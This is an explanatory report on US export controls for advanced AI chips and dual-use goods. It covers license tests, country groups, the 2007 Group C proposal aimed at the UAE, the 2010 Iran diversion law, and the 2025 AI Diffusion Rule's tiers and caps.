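# Stricter Export Conditions for High-Risk Countries: Chip Smuggling, Surveillance and Rights Abuses

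## How export rules treat countries differently

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or transfer of goods, software and technology to other countries. Governments use them to keep weapons, and the equipment and know-how to make them, away from adversaries. Some also use them to keep surveillance tools away from police forces that would use them against dissidents. The controls usually vary by destination. A computer that a German company can order freely may need government permission for export to Vietnam, and would almost certainly be refused permission for Iran. Since 2022, the most closely watched controls have been US controls on the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. Much of the debate over them is about which countries should face stricter terms, and why.

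### Licenses and the reach of US rules

An export license is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given country or user, or for a given use. In the United States, the State Department licenses arms, the Treasury runs embargoes, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle nuclear technology and equipment. AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR mostly cover dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or security uses.

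An item subject to the EAR does not always need a license. Other parts of the regulations determine whether it does. Even when they require a license, a license exception may let the exporter ship without one if it meets stated conditions.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is based in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of its products, so a rule covering only goods that leave American ports would miss much of the trade. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything in the United States, US-origin items wherever they are, and foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. That share is usually 25% of the product's value, but 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A foreign machine with 15% controlled US parts is therefore subject to the EAR if it is going to Iran but not if it is going to Brazil. Some sensitive goods are subject to the EAR if they contain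 any US content.

The direct-product rule matters more for chips. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2011), an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Chip factories depend heavily on US design software and US machinery, so few advanced chips fall outside the rule. Because a factory may not know exactly what a customer's design can do, BIS (2023) gave foundries a rule of thumb in October 2023. If a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should presume the chip needs a license unless it can show otherwise.

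### One shipment, four tests

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license can depend on its classification, destination, end user or end use. Suppose a company in Taiwan assembles 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and sells them to a data-center operator in Vietnam under the October 2023 rules.

Export controls depend first on the item being exported. BIS classifies advanced AI chips under the number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000, well inside the controlled range. A separate threshold for performance density covers less powerful chips. BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many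 smaller chips to match a restricted one, according to *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, a law firm's note published on Mondaq in October 2023.

The seller needs a license solely because the destination is Vietnam, and would not need one if the buyer were a German company in Frankfurt.

The end user's ownership matters as much as its location. If the Vietnamese operator's parent company is headquartered in Beijing, officials presume they will refuse the license. Moving the project to Frankfurt would not change this, because the license requirement applies to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries wherever they operate. BIS added this test out of concern that Chinese firms would set up data centers abroad and train their AI models there. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements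 extend to D5* (2026) reports that the agency issued guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that need a license to receive specified items.

Finally, license requirements depend on the end use. An exporter who knows that an item will be used to make chemical or biological weapons needs a license for any country, according to eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*. Exporters also need a license to send certain less sensitive goods to Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua or Venezuela for a military end use. The Vietnamese operator might also sell remote access to its servers, letting a Chinese customer use the chips without taking possession of them. Since November 2026, this has required a license once such customers get more than 12 million TPP, roughly 750 H100s.

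The end-user and end-use tests depend largely on what the exporter knows, or ought to know, at the time of sale. A front company with a clean record and a plausible business plan can pass both. A test based on destination does not require the seller to detect the deception, which is the main practical argument for country-wide terms. But it is much cruder, since it also applies to every honest hospital and university in the country.

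### Country groups and review policies

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, each with its own criteria. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* lists the countries in each group. Group C is currently empty.

| Group | Basis | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Membership of international export-control arrangements on arms, missiles, chemical and biological goods, and nuclear goods | Germany, Japan |
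| A:5 | Trusted partners | Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| A:6 | Partners with narrower privileges than A:5 | Israel |
| B | Favorable treatment for some items under national security controls | Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore |
| D:1 | National security concern | Vietnam |
| D:2 and D:3 | Nuclear concern; chemical and biological concern | Iraq |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | Saudi Arabia |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia |
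| E:1 and E:2 | Support for terrorism; unilateral US embargo | Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria |

A country can belong to several groups at once. Israel is in both A:6 and D:4, so a rule aimed at D:4 has to specify which membership takes precedence. Countries can also change groups, as when BIS moved Venezuela from Group B to D:1 through D:4 in May 2019 (BIS, 2019). The State Department decides which countries are in D:5, and BIS copies its list of arms embargoes.

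When an export requires a license, the review policy determines how officials judge the application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. The review policy can matter more than the license requirement itself, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

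### Conditions on a license

Approval usually comes with limits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, a license covers only the transaction described in the application, and officials may approve the application in part or attach conditions. They can also propose conditions during review. If they tell the applicant by letter that they intend to refuse, the two sides may still negotiate changes and get the foreign buyer's agreement to them. The license holder must tell the buyer and end users which conditions apply to them. A false statement in the application voids the license.

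The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips contains most of the usual types, largely as promises that the applicant must make to get case-by-case review at all:

- A quantity cap limits the computing power of a given chip model sent to China and Macau to 50% of what US customers have received of the same model. If US buyers have taken 400,000 units, at most 200,000 may go.
- Customer checks fall on the data center that receives the chips, which must screen its own clients to keep military and other prohibited users off the machines. The applicant also has to list intended remote users from eight destinations, among them China, Russia and Iran.
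- The applicant must describe the site's physical security. An independent US laboratory tests samples from each shipment before it leaves, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.
- A data center that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a trained model) to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.

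Inspecting the recipient is an older tool. Before granting a license, officials can check the recipient's identity and reliability. *Application Processing, Issuance and/or Denial* (2001), a rulebook from BIS's predecessor agency, BXA, already included this pre-license check. Officials can also visit after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. If BIS cannot confirm that a company is a genuine and reliable recipient, it may put the company on its Unverified List.

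Reporting is the lightest condition, and exporters can sometimes avoid a license altogether by filing reports. The November 2026 chip rule exempts US-headquartered buyers in five countries from its new license requirement if the exporter does so.

Resale limits come partly from the license itself, because a sale to someone it does not name may need new permission. The November 2026 rule also requires exporters to tell recipients that a later switch to restricted remote access will need BIS authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These conditions are only as effective as the checks on compliance. BIS can revoke a license after a breach, but by then the chips are already abroad and may have been moved again.

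### Diversion and misuse

In this report, a high-risk destination is a country that gets stricter export terms because of the risk of diversion, misuse or both. Diversion means that an item reaches a user, use or country that its export terms do not allow. The goods usually move on, often through a transshipment hub, a place through which large volumes of goods pass on the way to other countries. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes an alleged case in which intermediaries smuggled Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Misuse means that the approved recipient keeps the goods but uses them for repression, unlawful surveillance or other abuse.

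BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Brazil among five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", although Brazil is an electoral democracy with independent courts and a free press. The United States is worried about where the chips might go next, rather than what the Brazilian government would do with them.

With China, by contrast, the concern is how AI chips are used inside the country. Smugglers are trying to get chips into China, so a chip sold there lawfully is unlikely to be smuggled out again. BIS justified its controls partly by citing China's surveillance efforts, along with its military modernization, but it framed surveillance as a threat to US national security rather than a wrong to the people being watched.

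Measures against chip smuggling and measures against rights abuses are poor substitutes for each other. An inspector who counts every chip in a police data center can rule out diversion but does not learn whether the police use the chips to track a minority. Vetting buyers for human rights abuses can miss smugglers, because a trading company founded last month has no record of abuse and would pass, then could forward the servers to China.

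The standards for judging applications can also overlook rights abuses. For the five countries in the November 2026 rule, officials consider how effective each country's export controls are and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. A government with excellent customs officers would do well on both criteria even if it routinely spied on journalists.

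One review can cover both risks, as it does under the nuclear provisions in Part 744 of the EAR. Officials weigh a country's own nuclear intentions and, separately, whether its export controls are good enough to prevent diversion to someone else's program.

Remote access doesn't fit neatly into either category. The chip stays in the data center, whose owner may be reputable, but a customer who could not have bought the chip can still use its computing power.

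### Chip licenses after October 2023

The first US restrictions on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, required a license for exports to China, including Hong Kong, and Macau. Over the following year, BIS saw Chinese entities use third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items, according to another law firm's note on Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). BIS responded in October 2023 by extending the requirement, effective November 17, to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. Because of this exclusion, Israel needed no license even though it was in D:4.

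The earlier Mondaq note lists 45 destinations, including China and Macau. Applications for 23 of them (Macau and the arms-embargoed countries) faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the other 22, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, got a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. For ordinary buyers in Saudi Arabia or Vietnam, the new terms meant paperwork and delay more than refusal, and they gave BIS a record of who was buying.

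BIS said it widened the scope because of diversion to China and Macau, but it took the countries from lists drawn up for other purposes. Countries were in D:4 because of missile proliferation and in D:5 because of arms embargoes, and neither shows that chips pass through them on the way to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia were in none of the three groups, but all four regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips in the years after the China controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

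In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace the 2023 arrangement with worldwide country tiers and quotas, but these never took effect in practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored the requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added those four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

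## The 2007 US proposal to list diversion hubs

The 2023 chip rule borrowed its country lists from other controls, but BIS had considered a list specifically for diversion in 2007. On February 26 of that year, BIS asked for comments in *Country Group C* (2007) on a plan to fill an empty slot in the EAR with "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The document was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which US agencies use to test an idea before drafting a rule. BIS gave the public two weeks to reply.

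Until then, the United States had relied mostly on persuasion. Juster, then head of BIS, described a Transshipment Initiative in a 2002 speech, and the Commerce Department later posted export control attachés in several hubs, trained foreign officials and met with freight forwarders and shipping lines. BIS presented Group C as part of the same effort to strengthen the hubs' own controls, but listed countries would now face a penalty.

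### Dubai and the Khan network

BIS named no countries, but exporters could easily guess which it meant. Burns (2007), in *Coming Soon*, a post on an export-law blog the next day, called the notice a warning to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Christopher Padilla, the Commerce official who signed it, had already warned the UAE in a talk to a Washington trade group. According to ExportLawBlog's *BIS to UAE*, Padilla complained of an "alarming lack of oversight" at the ports of Dubai and Abu Dhabi and threatened unspecified US action if the UAE did not have working export controls within months.

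Traders in Dubai, the UAE's commercial capital, re-exported up to 70% of its imports in the 1990s, according to *Dubai* by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a non-profit that campaigns for strict export controls. Companies in the Jebel Ali free zone paid no import or export duties, and more than 300 Iranian companies had operated there by 2005. Trade with Iran through Dubai's ports nearly tripled between 1997 and 2001, from 4.3 billion to 12 billion dirhams, according to the Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology*. Much of this trade was lawful, which made unlawful shipments easier to hide.

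The worst known case was the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who sold weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ran a computer company in Dubai. In 1994 and 1995 Tahir allegedly arranged to ship two containers of parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, through Dubai to Iran for about $3 million. Between 2002 and 2003 a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts and shipped them to a Dubai trading company. Authorities seized five containers of these parts on the way to Libya in October 2003.

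The route let everyone along it deny responsibility. Malaysian police cleared the factory because no document showed that it had exported anything to Libya. Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project called this "automatic deniability" in a 2004 newspaper article, which BIS's *Record of Comments* (2007) reproduces.

Smugglers also sent more ordinary goods through Dubai. US prosecutors alleged that managers of Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai firm, sent Iran electronic components that could be used in roadside bombs. Other cases involved poultry vaccine and forklift radiators. The US embargo on Iran covered even these goods, but exporters could usually send them to Dubai without a license.

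### Five criteria

BIS proposed five criteria for listing a country. It did not say how much weight each would carry or how many a country had to meet, and it reserved the right to use others.

- Transit and transshipment volume is easy to measure, but it shows how much opportunity smugglers have rather than how much they divert. Dubai was the world's sixth-largest container port in 2005. Singapore and Hong Kong were larger, so a well-run port could look worse than a lax one. A government can do little to improve on this criterion without giving up trade.
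- Inadequate export and re-export controls are something officials can check, by asking whether a country has a law, a list of controlled goods and an office that issues licenses. The UAE had no comprehensive export control law in early 2007 and plainly failed. BIS did not define "inadequate", however, and a government can pass a law long before it is able to enforce it.
- Demonstrated inability to control diversion comes closest to measuring results, and there were two decades of cases against the UAE. But the number of known cases also depends on how hard investigators look. A port where US agents work closely with local customs may produce more of them than a port nobody watches.
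- A government "not directly involved in diversion activities" is an odd entry, because it makes innocence count toward a listing. BIS did not explain it. It probably meant that Group C was for governments that failed to stop private smugglers, while a government that diverted goods itself would deserve something harsher, such as an embargo. On that reading it is a condition of eligibility and says nothing about risk, since it is equally true of Dubai and Denmark. The line is also hard to draw. Milhollin and Motz reported that in 2003 UAE customs officials let 66 electrical switches, ideal for detonating nuclear weapons, go to a Pakistani businessman over Washington's protests.
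- Unwillingness or inability to cooperate in interdiction, meaning the stopping of suspect shipments, is the criterion most open to political judgment. The switches counted against the UAE. In its favor, it agreed in December 2004 to let US customs officers work in Dubai, the first country in the Middle East to do so. Those officers screened cargo bound for the United States, though, which did little to stop cargo bound for Iran.

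None of the five criteria covers where a hub's goods go. The Wisconsin Project's *Comments on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2007) suggested also considering how much a country traded with states such as Iran, both in total and as a share of its trade. That would have distinguished Dubai from equally busy ports with few Iranian customers.

BIS was also vague about the consequences. It might withdraw license exceptions, require licenses for more items or tighten its end-user and end-use controls. Exporters could expect to file more applications and wait longer while officials checked buyers, and officials might refuse more applications or attach more conditions. BIS did not say which goods the changes would cover.

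### The public comments

BIS received nine comments, including seven from exporters and their trade associations and one from the Dubai Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Compliance managers at two technology companies, Hittite Microwave and Extreme Networks, asked BIS which countries it had in mind, because they could not judge the effect on their business without a list.

The Wisconsin Project wanted the UAE among the first countries on the list. It called for licenses on more goods, stricter review and more frequent checks on buyers, and argued that a listing backed by real restrictions might push the UAE to adopt its own controls. The export manager of Pacific Sky Supply also supported the proposal and asked BIS to add Malaysia, citing the country's unwillingness to help with interdiction.

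The Telecommunications Industry Association, with 600 member companies, strongly opposed the proposal. It expected slower licensing to shift sales to foreign competitors whose equipment might be less secure, so the United States would lose trade without becoming safer. Some of its members also ran factories and distribution centers in countries that BIS might list, so a delay in one hub could hold up deliveries across a region. The association estimated that a large firm already spent more than $637,000 a year on its compliance program, before any costs Group C would add.

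Its point about competitors was stronger. A telecom buyer in Dubai could buy from European or Asian suppliers that faced no such license requirement. The objection is weaker for today's advanced AI chips, because few of them fall outside US rules.

### How the UAE avoided a listing

On March 12, the day comments were due, the UAE's economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said that the country was approving an export control law drafted with the Commerce Department's help. She was "very confident" that the law would keep the UAE out of Group C, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). Later that week Padilla told US officials that the UAE would not be on the list, according to Burns's *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List* (2007), which cited the Financial Times. Less than three weeks had passed since the notice, and the UAE's cabinet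 had approved only a draft of the law.

The UAE's president issued the law, Federal Law No. 13 of 2007, on August 31, according to *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007), a report by the state news agency WAM. The law let the authorities ban or restrict imports, exports and re-exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The provisions on sensitive goods followed Singapore's law and covered the free zones, through which most re-exports passed.

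BIS never put the Group C proposal into effect. Burns (2008) wrote that the Commerce Department had retracted its threat after noting the UAE's new law.

### The 2010 Iran sanctions law

Three years later, Congress wrote the idea into statute, but only for goods reaching Iran. The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act became law on July 1, 2010. Its provisions on diversion are in sections 8542 and 8543 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code.

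The Director of National Intelligence must first report to the President and Congress on every country whose government the Director believes allows certain goods, services or technology to pass through to Iran. The Director must update the report at least once a year and may keep it classified. The report covers US-origin items that are on US control lists and would make a material contribution to Iran's unconventional weapons, missiles, advanced conventional arms or support for terrorism, as well as anything the UN Security Council has barred from export to Iran.

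The President must then designate a country as a Destination of Diversion Concern on determining that its government allows "substantial" diversion of this kind. Congress kept three of the 2007 criteria, on weak controls, failure to stop diversion and lack of cooperation. It replaced the volume of trade passing through a country with the volume of goods actually diverted to Iran, which measures risk better but is harder to obtain. It also dropped the puzzling entry about governments with no direct involvement. A government can meet the test without being complicit, because "demonstrated inability" to control diversion counts against it.

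If the President found that a Gulf state was allowing the diversion of US-made carbon fiber, the President would designate the country and send Congress a list of the diverted goods. Within 45 days, exporters would need a license to ship the listed carbon fiber there. BIS had left open how strictly it would treat applications for Group C countries, but Congress required a presumption of denial, even for a local aircraft maker with a clean record.

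The President may delay the license requirement for 12 months if the country's government is taking steps to build or strengthen its export controls, stop diversion to Iran and enforce UN sanctions. The President must also judge that US help with the country's controls is appropriate, and report to Congress on the steps the government is taking. The President can renew the delay for a year at a time on the same terms, with no limit on the number of renewals, so a country could stay designated indefinitely without US exporters needing any extra licenses. The designation ends when the President certifies that the country has strengthened its controls enough to prevent diversion to Iran.

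According to *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production* (Caves and Lincy, 2025), an analysis on the Wisconsin Project's Iran Watch site, no president had designated a country by February 2025. Caves and Lincy thought the tool was too narrow because it relies on US control lists, while Iran builds drones and missiles partly from common components that fall below the lists' thresholds. They also thought it was too blunt because it would treat a long-established importer of listed goods like a one-person company registered last month. They considered this approach impractical and economically damaging when applied to a trading partner as large as China.

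Caves and Lincy proposed stricter licensing only for buyers with warning signs, such as recent registration, a shared address or a sole proprietor. This would ease the burden on honest firms, but smugglers could adapt by buying older companies.

### Was the threat more useful than a listing?

BIS's threat appears to have worked in the UAE without being carried out. The UAE enacted its first comprehensive export control law within about six months of the notice, and the minister had publicly linked the law to Group C. The authorities then used it to close 40 local and foreign companies that had allegedly helped send dual-use goods to Iran and elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2021). US exporters avoided the burdens that the telecom industry had feared. A listing might have weakened the UAE's incentive to act, since the country would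 already have been penalized. The Wisconsin Project expected a listing to prompt reform, but BIS listed no countries, so neither prediction was tested.

The timing also makes the threat look more influential than it was, because the UAE already had a law in progress. According to a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Abu Dhabi (2007), *Successful US - UAE Legal/Regulatory Workshop*, one of the law's drafters told visiting US officials in September 2007 that work on it had begun about three years earlier. The drafter mentioned a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that required every country to adopt export controls, and the help of US-sponsored workshops. The threat may still have hurried the cabinet along.

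Putting the law into practice took much longer. At the September workshop, the UAE's lawyers were still asking how to set up a licensing system, and their list of controlled goods copied one that Singapore was about to replace with one containing over 1,000 more items. A State Department (2008) letter the next year listed regulations and a licensing authority among the remaining steps. The committee in charge of the law first met in May 2009, about 20 months after the president issued it, according to a US cable released by WikiLeaks (2009). Even then, the law did not normally cover cargo that stayed aboard ship in a UAE port. Padilla had given up the threat in exchange for a draft, so BIS could no longer use it to press for enforcement.

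By then the UAE had another reason to reform. It wanted nuclear power reactors, and in April 2008 it made broad promises to keep nuclear materials and technology secure, as *Export Control Development in the United Arab Emirates* (Early 2009) describes. A nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States took effect in December 2009. The influence of these negotiations is difficult to separate from that of a warning BIS had dropped two years before.

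Goods kept moving to Iran through the UAE. Between December 2007 and November 2008, one smuggler sent at least seven shipments of vacuum pump equipment, which can be used to enrich uranium, through a UAE free zone. According to the FBI, another group bought more than 105,000 parts from October 2007 to June 2011 and routed them to Iran through a Dubai company. In June 2008, the head of BIS visited the UAE and was still pressing officials over US technology and Iran's nuclear program (BIS, 2008). In 2024, the Commerce Department added 14 companies and other bodies outside Iran to its Entity List for supplying Iran, and five of them were in the UAE.

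These cases prove that diversion continued, but not that it continued at the same rate. According to the Wisconsin Project's chronology, the UAE stopped more suspicious cargo after 2007, and better enforcement uncovers more cases. It is also unclear whether a listing would have worked better. A license requirement would have given US officials the names of buyers of goods that previously needed no license, and helped exporters whose customers were lying to them. It would have done less to stop smugglers who already ignored license requirements, as several in the chronology did.

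A threat is also less effective if nobody expects the government to act on it. Caves and Lincy suggested designating Hong Kong under the 2010 law but delaying the license requirement, as a warning to other hubs. Padilla had held up Hong Kong as the model of good export controls in his talk warning the UAE. A BIS (2026) rule added the UAE to the trusted partners in Group A:5 in July 2026. When the agency named five countries as diversion risks that November, it still left Group C empty.

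## The AI Diffusion Rule's three tiers

In January 2025, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country but exempted the countries that BIS trusted most. This was nearly the reverse of its 2007 Group C proposal, which would have targeted only a few transshipment hubs. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked the rule among the Biden administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policy.

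BIS issued the rule on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. It took effect at once, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which reproduces part of the official text. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that deadline. Exporters therefore never had to comply with the caps, and the caps' effect on smuggling is unknown.

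### Who was in each tier

BIS divided the world into three groups, which most lawyers and analysts called tiers. The members and terms below come from the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

| Tier | Members | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No license and no cap for companies based in the tier, once the buyer signs a certificate |
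| Middle | All other countries, about 150 | License needed for large orders; presumption of approval up to a national cap |
| Bottom | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Presumption of denial |

The rule gives no total for the middle tier, but it contained roughly 151 countries. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 18 were in the top tier (along with Taiwan, which is not a member) and 24 were in the bottom tier.

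Law firms disagree about whether the bottom tier includes Cyprus. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) leaves it out, while Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) includes it. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 25 embargoed destinations, a total that is correct only if Cyprus is among them. Group D:5 follows US arms embargoes, so Cyprus, a member of the European Union, was apparently placed in the same tier as North Korea for reasons unrelated to chips.

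The terms also depended on who owned the buyer. A data center in Frankfurt with a Polish parent company could not use the top tier's exemption. It would have needed a license for a large order, though officials would have presumed approval. A Frankfurt data center with a Chinese parent faced a presumption of denial, as it had since 2023.

BIS also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. Exporters needed a license to send abroad the weights of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, unless the recipient was headquartered in a top-tier country and met security conditions. Published weights were exempt.

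### The national cap

From 2025 through 2027, BIS would presume approval of applications to export chips to a middle-tier country until the chips licensed for that country reached a combined TPP of 790,000,000. It would refuse applications after that.

The cap of 790,000,000 TPP was equivalent to about 49,900 H100s, using the chip's exact TPP of 15,832 instead of the rounded 16,000. Dividing the rule's other TPP limits by 15,832 converts them to H100s.

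| Limit | TPP | H100s (TPP ÷ 15,832) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National cap after doubling | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
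| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

BIS did not count chips that had arrived before 2025. If three Portuguese companies had applied in turn for 20,000 H100s each, the first two orders would have brought the total to 40,000, and officials would presumably have approved both. The third would have raised the total to 60,000. However trustworthy the third company was, officials would have refused at least half of its order because the first two had already used most of Portugal's allowance.

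A government could raise its country's chip cap by up to 100% through an agreement with the United States to protect the chips. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these agreements would also align the country's export controls and clean energy efforts with those of the United States.

Every middle-tier country started with the same cap, which allowed one H100 for every 28,000 people in India and one for every eight people in Iceland. Caps based on population would have treated Indians more equally, but they would also have let a large country build a cluster big enough to train a leading model, and BIS wanted to keep such training in top-tier countries.

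*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on roughly half that number of chips, which were older and less powerful. CSIS also calculated that the cap would fall to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,200 of the later GB300s. The permitted computing power would have stayed the same, since each newer chip does more work, but the cap would have become more restrictive because leading models need more computing power every year.

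### Small orders

A middle-tier buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and these chips did not count toward the national cap. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and would not pass the chips to prohibited users. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The White House expected most chip orders to qualify, especially those from universities and medical institutions.

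For some countries this was a relaxation. CSIS noted that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a license for any purchase and could now make small ones without one. The same was true of Vietnam, so the operator in the earlier example could have bought its 800 H100s without a license. Malaysia and Poland, which previously had no license requirement, now faced a cap.

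Smugglers could also have exploited the exception because its limit applied to each ultimate owner. A smuggler who set up 30 companies under different owners could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the national cap for all three years. BIS would have had the certificates to help investigators afterwards, but it would not have vetted the buyers beforehand.

### Validated end users

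A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user. BIS vets the company once and then lets it receive chips at approved sites without a license for each order. BIS opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule later created universal and national versions. Chips sent under either version did not count toward the national cap.

Universal status was for companies based in the top tier. It let them build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. US companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An operator with a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including at most 70,000 in Malaysia. CSIS thought that Oracle, a US cloud company planning to invest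 $6.5 billion in Malaysia, would probably exceed the 7% limit.

National status was open to companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier, but they needed separate approval for each country. The limit in each country rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to nearly 320,000 in 2027. BIS set it about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). In one passage of the rule, BIS required the two governments to reach an agreement first, but in another it wrote only that officials might seek assurances.

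CSIS counted 19 requirements for validated end users. Most were meant to prevent theft, diversion or Chinese influence:

- The data center had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for commercial cloud services handling unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.
- Server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
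- Twice a year, the company had to report how many chips it had at each site.
- The company could not depend on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from Chinese suppliers, and it had to disclose all but very small Chinese shareholdings.
- Applicants for national status had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested timing how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

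Without permission from BIS, the company could not train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the top tier, or rent chips to customers based outside it for such training. It could still rent them chips for running models.

These duties were easier to meet for large US cloud companies, which already had much of the necessary security and paperwork. CSIS pointed out that many middle-tier operators had built their networks with cheaper Chinese equipment and would have had to replace it.

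Applicants also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so. They had to ensure that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. Compliance with this duty is much harder to check than a chip count. The company itself would have had to find out what its customers were doing and report any breach to BIS. The duty applied only to validated end users. An interior ministry in a middle-tier country could have ordered 1,600 H100s a year as a small buyer, promising only to respect the prohibitions already in Part 744 of the EAR.

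### What the sorting measured

BIS gave two reasons for choosing the top-tier countries, both of which Gibson Dunn quotes. Their governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies", and companies there would use advanced AI in ways that served the interests of the United States and its allies. BIS therefore explicitly judged countries on the quality of their safeguards as well as their political alignment.

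Smuggling helped motivate the rule, as it had the 2023 controls, but neither reason for putting a country in the top tier concerns how many chips smugglers had moved through it. Neither concerns human rights either, though BIS warned in the preamble that AI models could assist mass surveillance. Switzerland and Saudi Arabia were both in the middle tier and had the same cap.

Analysts disagreed about what determined a country's tier. Gibson Dunn thought middle-tier governments had not yet adopted the kind of AI chip controls that top-tier governments had. According to The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), the top tier consisted of allies that had explicitly sided with Washington on China, particularly over export controls. CSIS suspected that countries were unofficially sorted by their governments' capacity and willingness to enforce US-style rules, or by their perceived diversion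 risk.

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, although all 27 apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports. The wording of the law therefore cannot explain why Spain was in the top tier and Portugal was not. Differences in enforcement or Washington's view of each government might.

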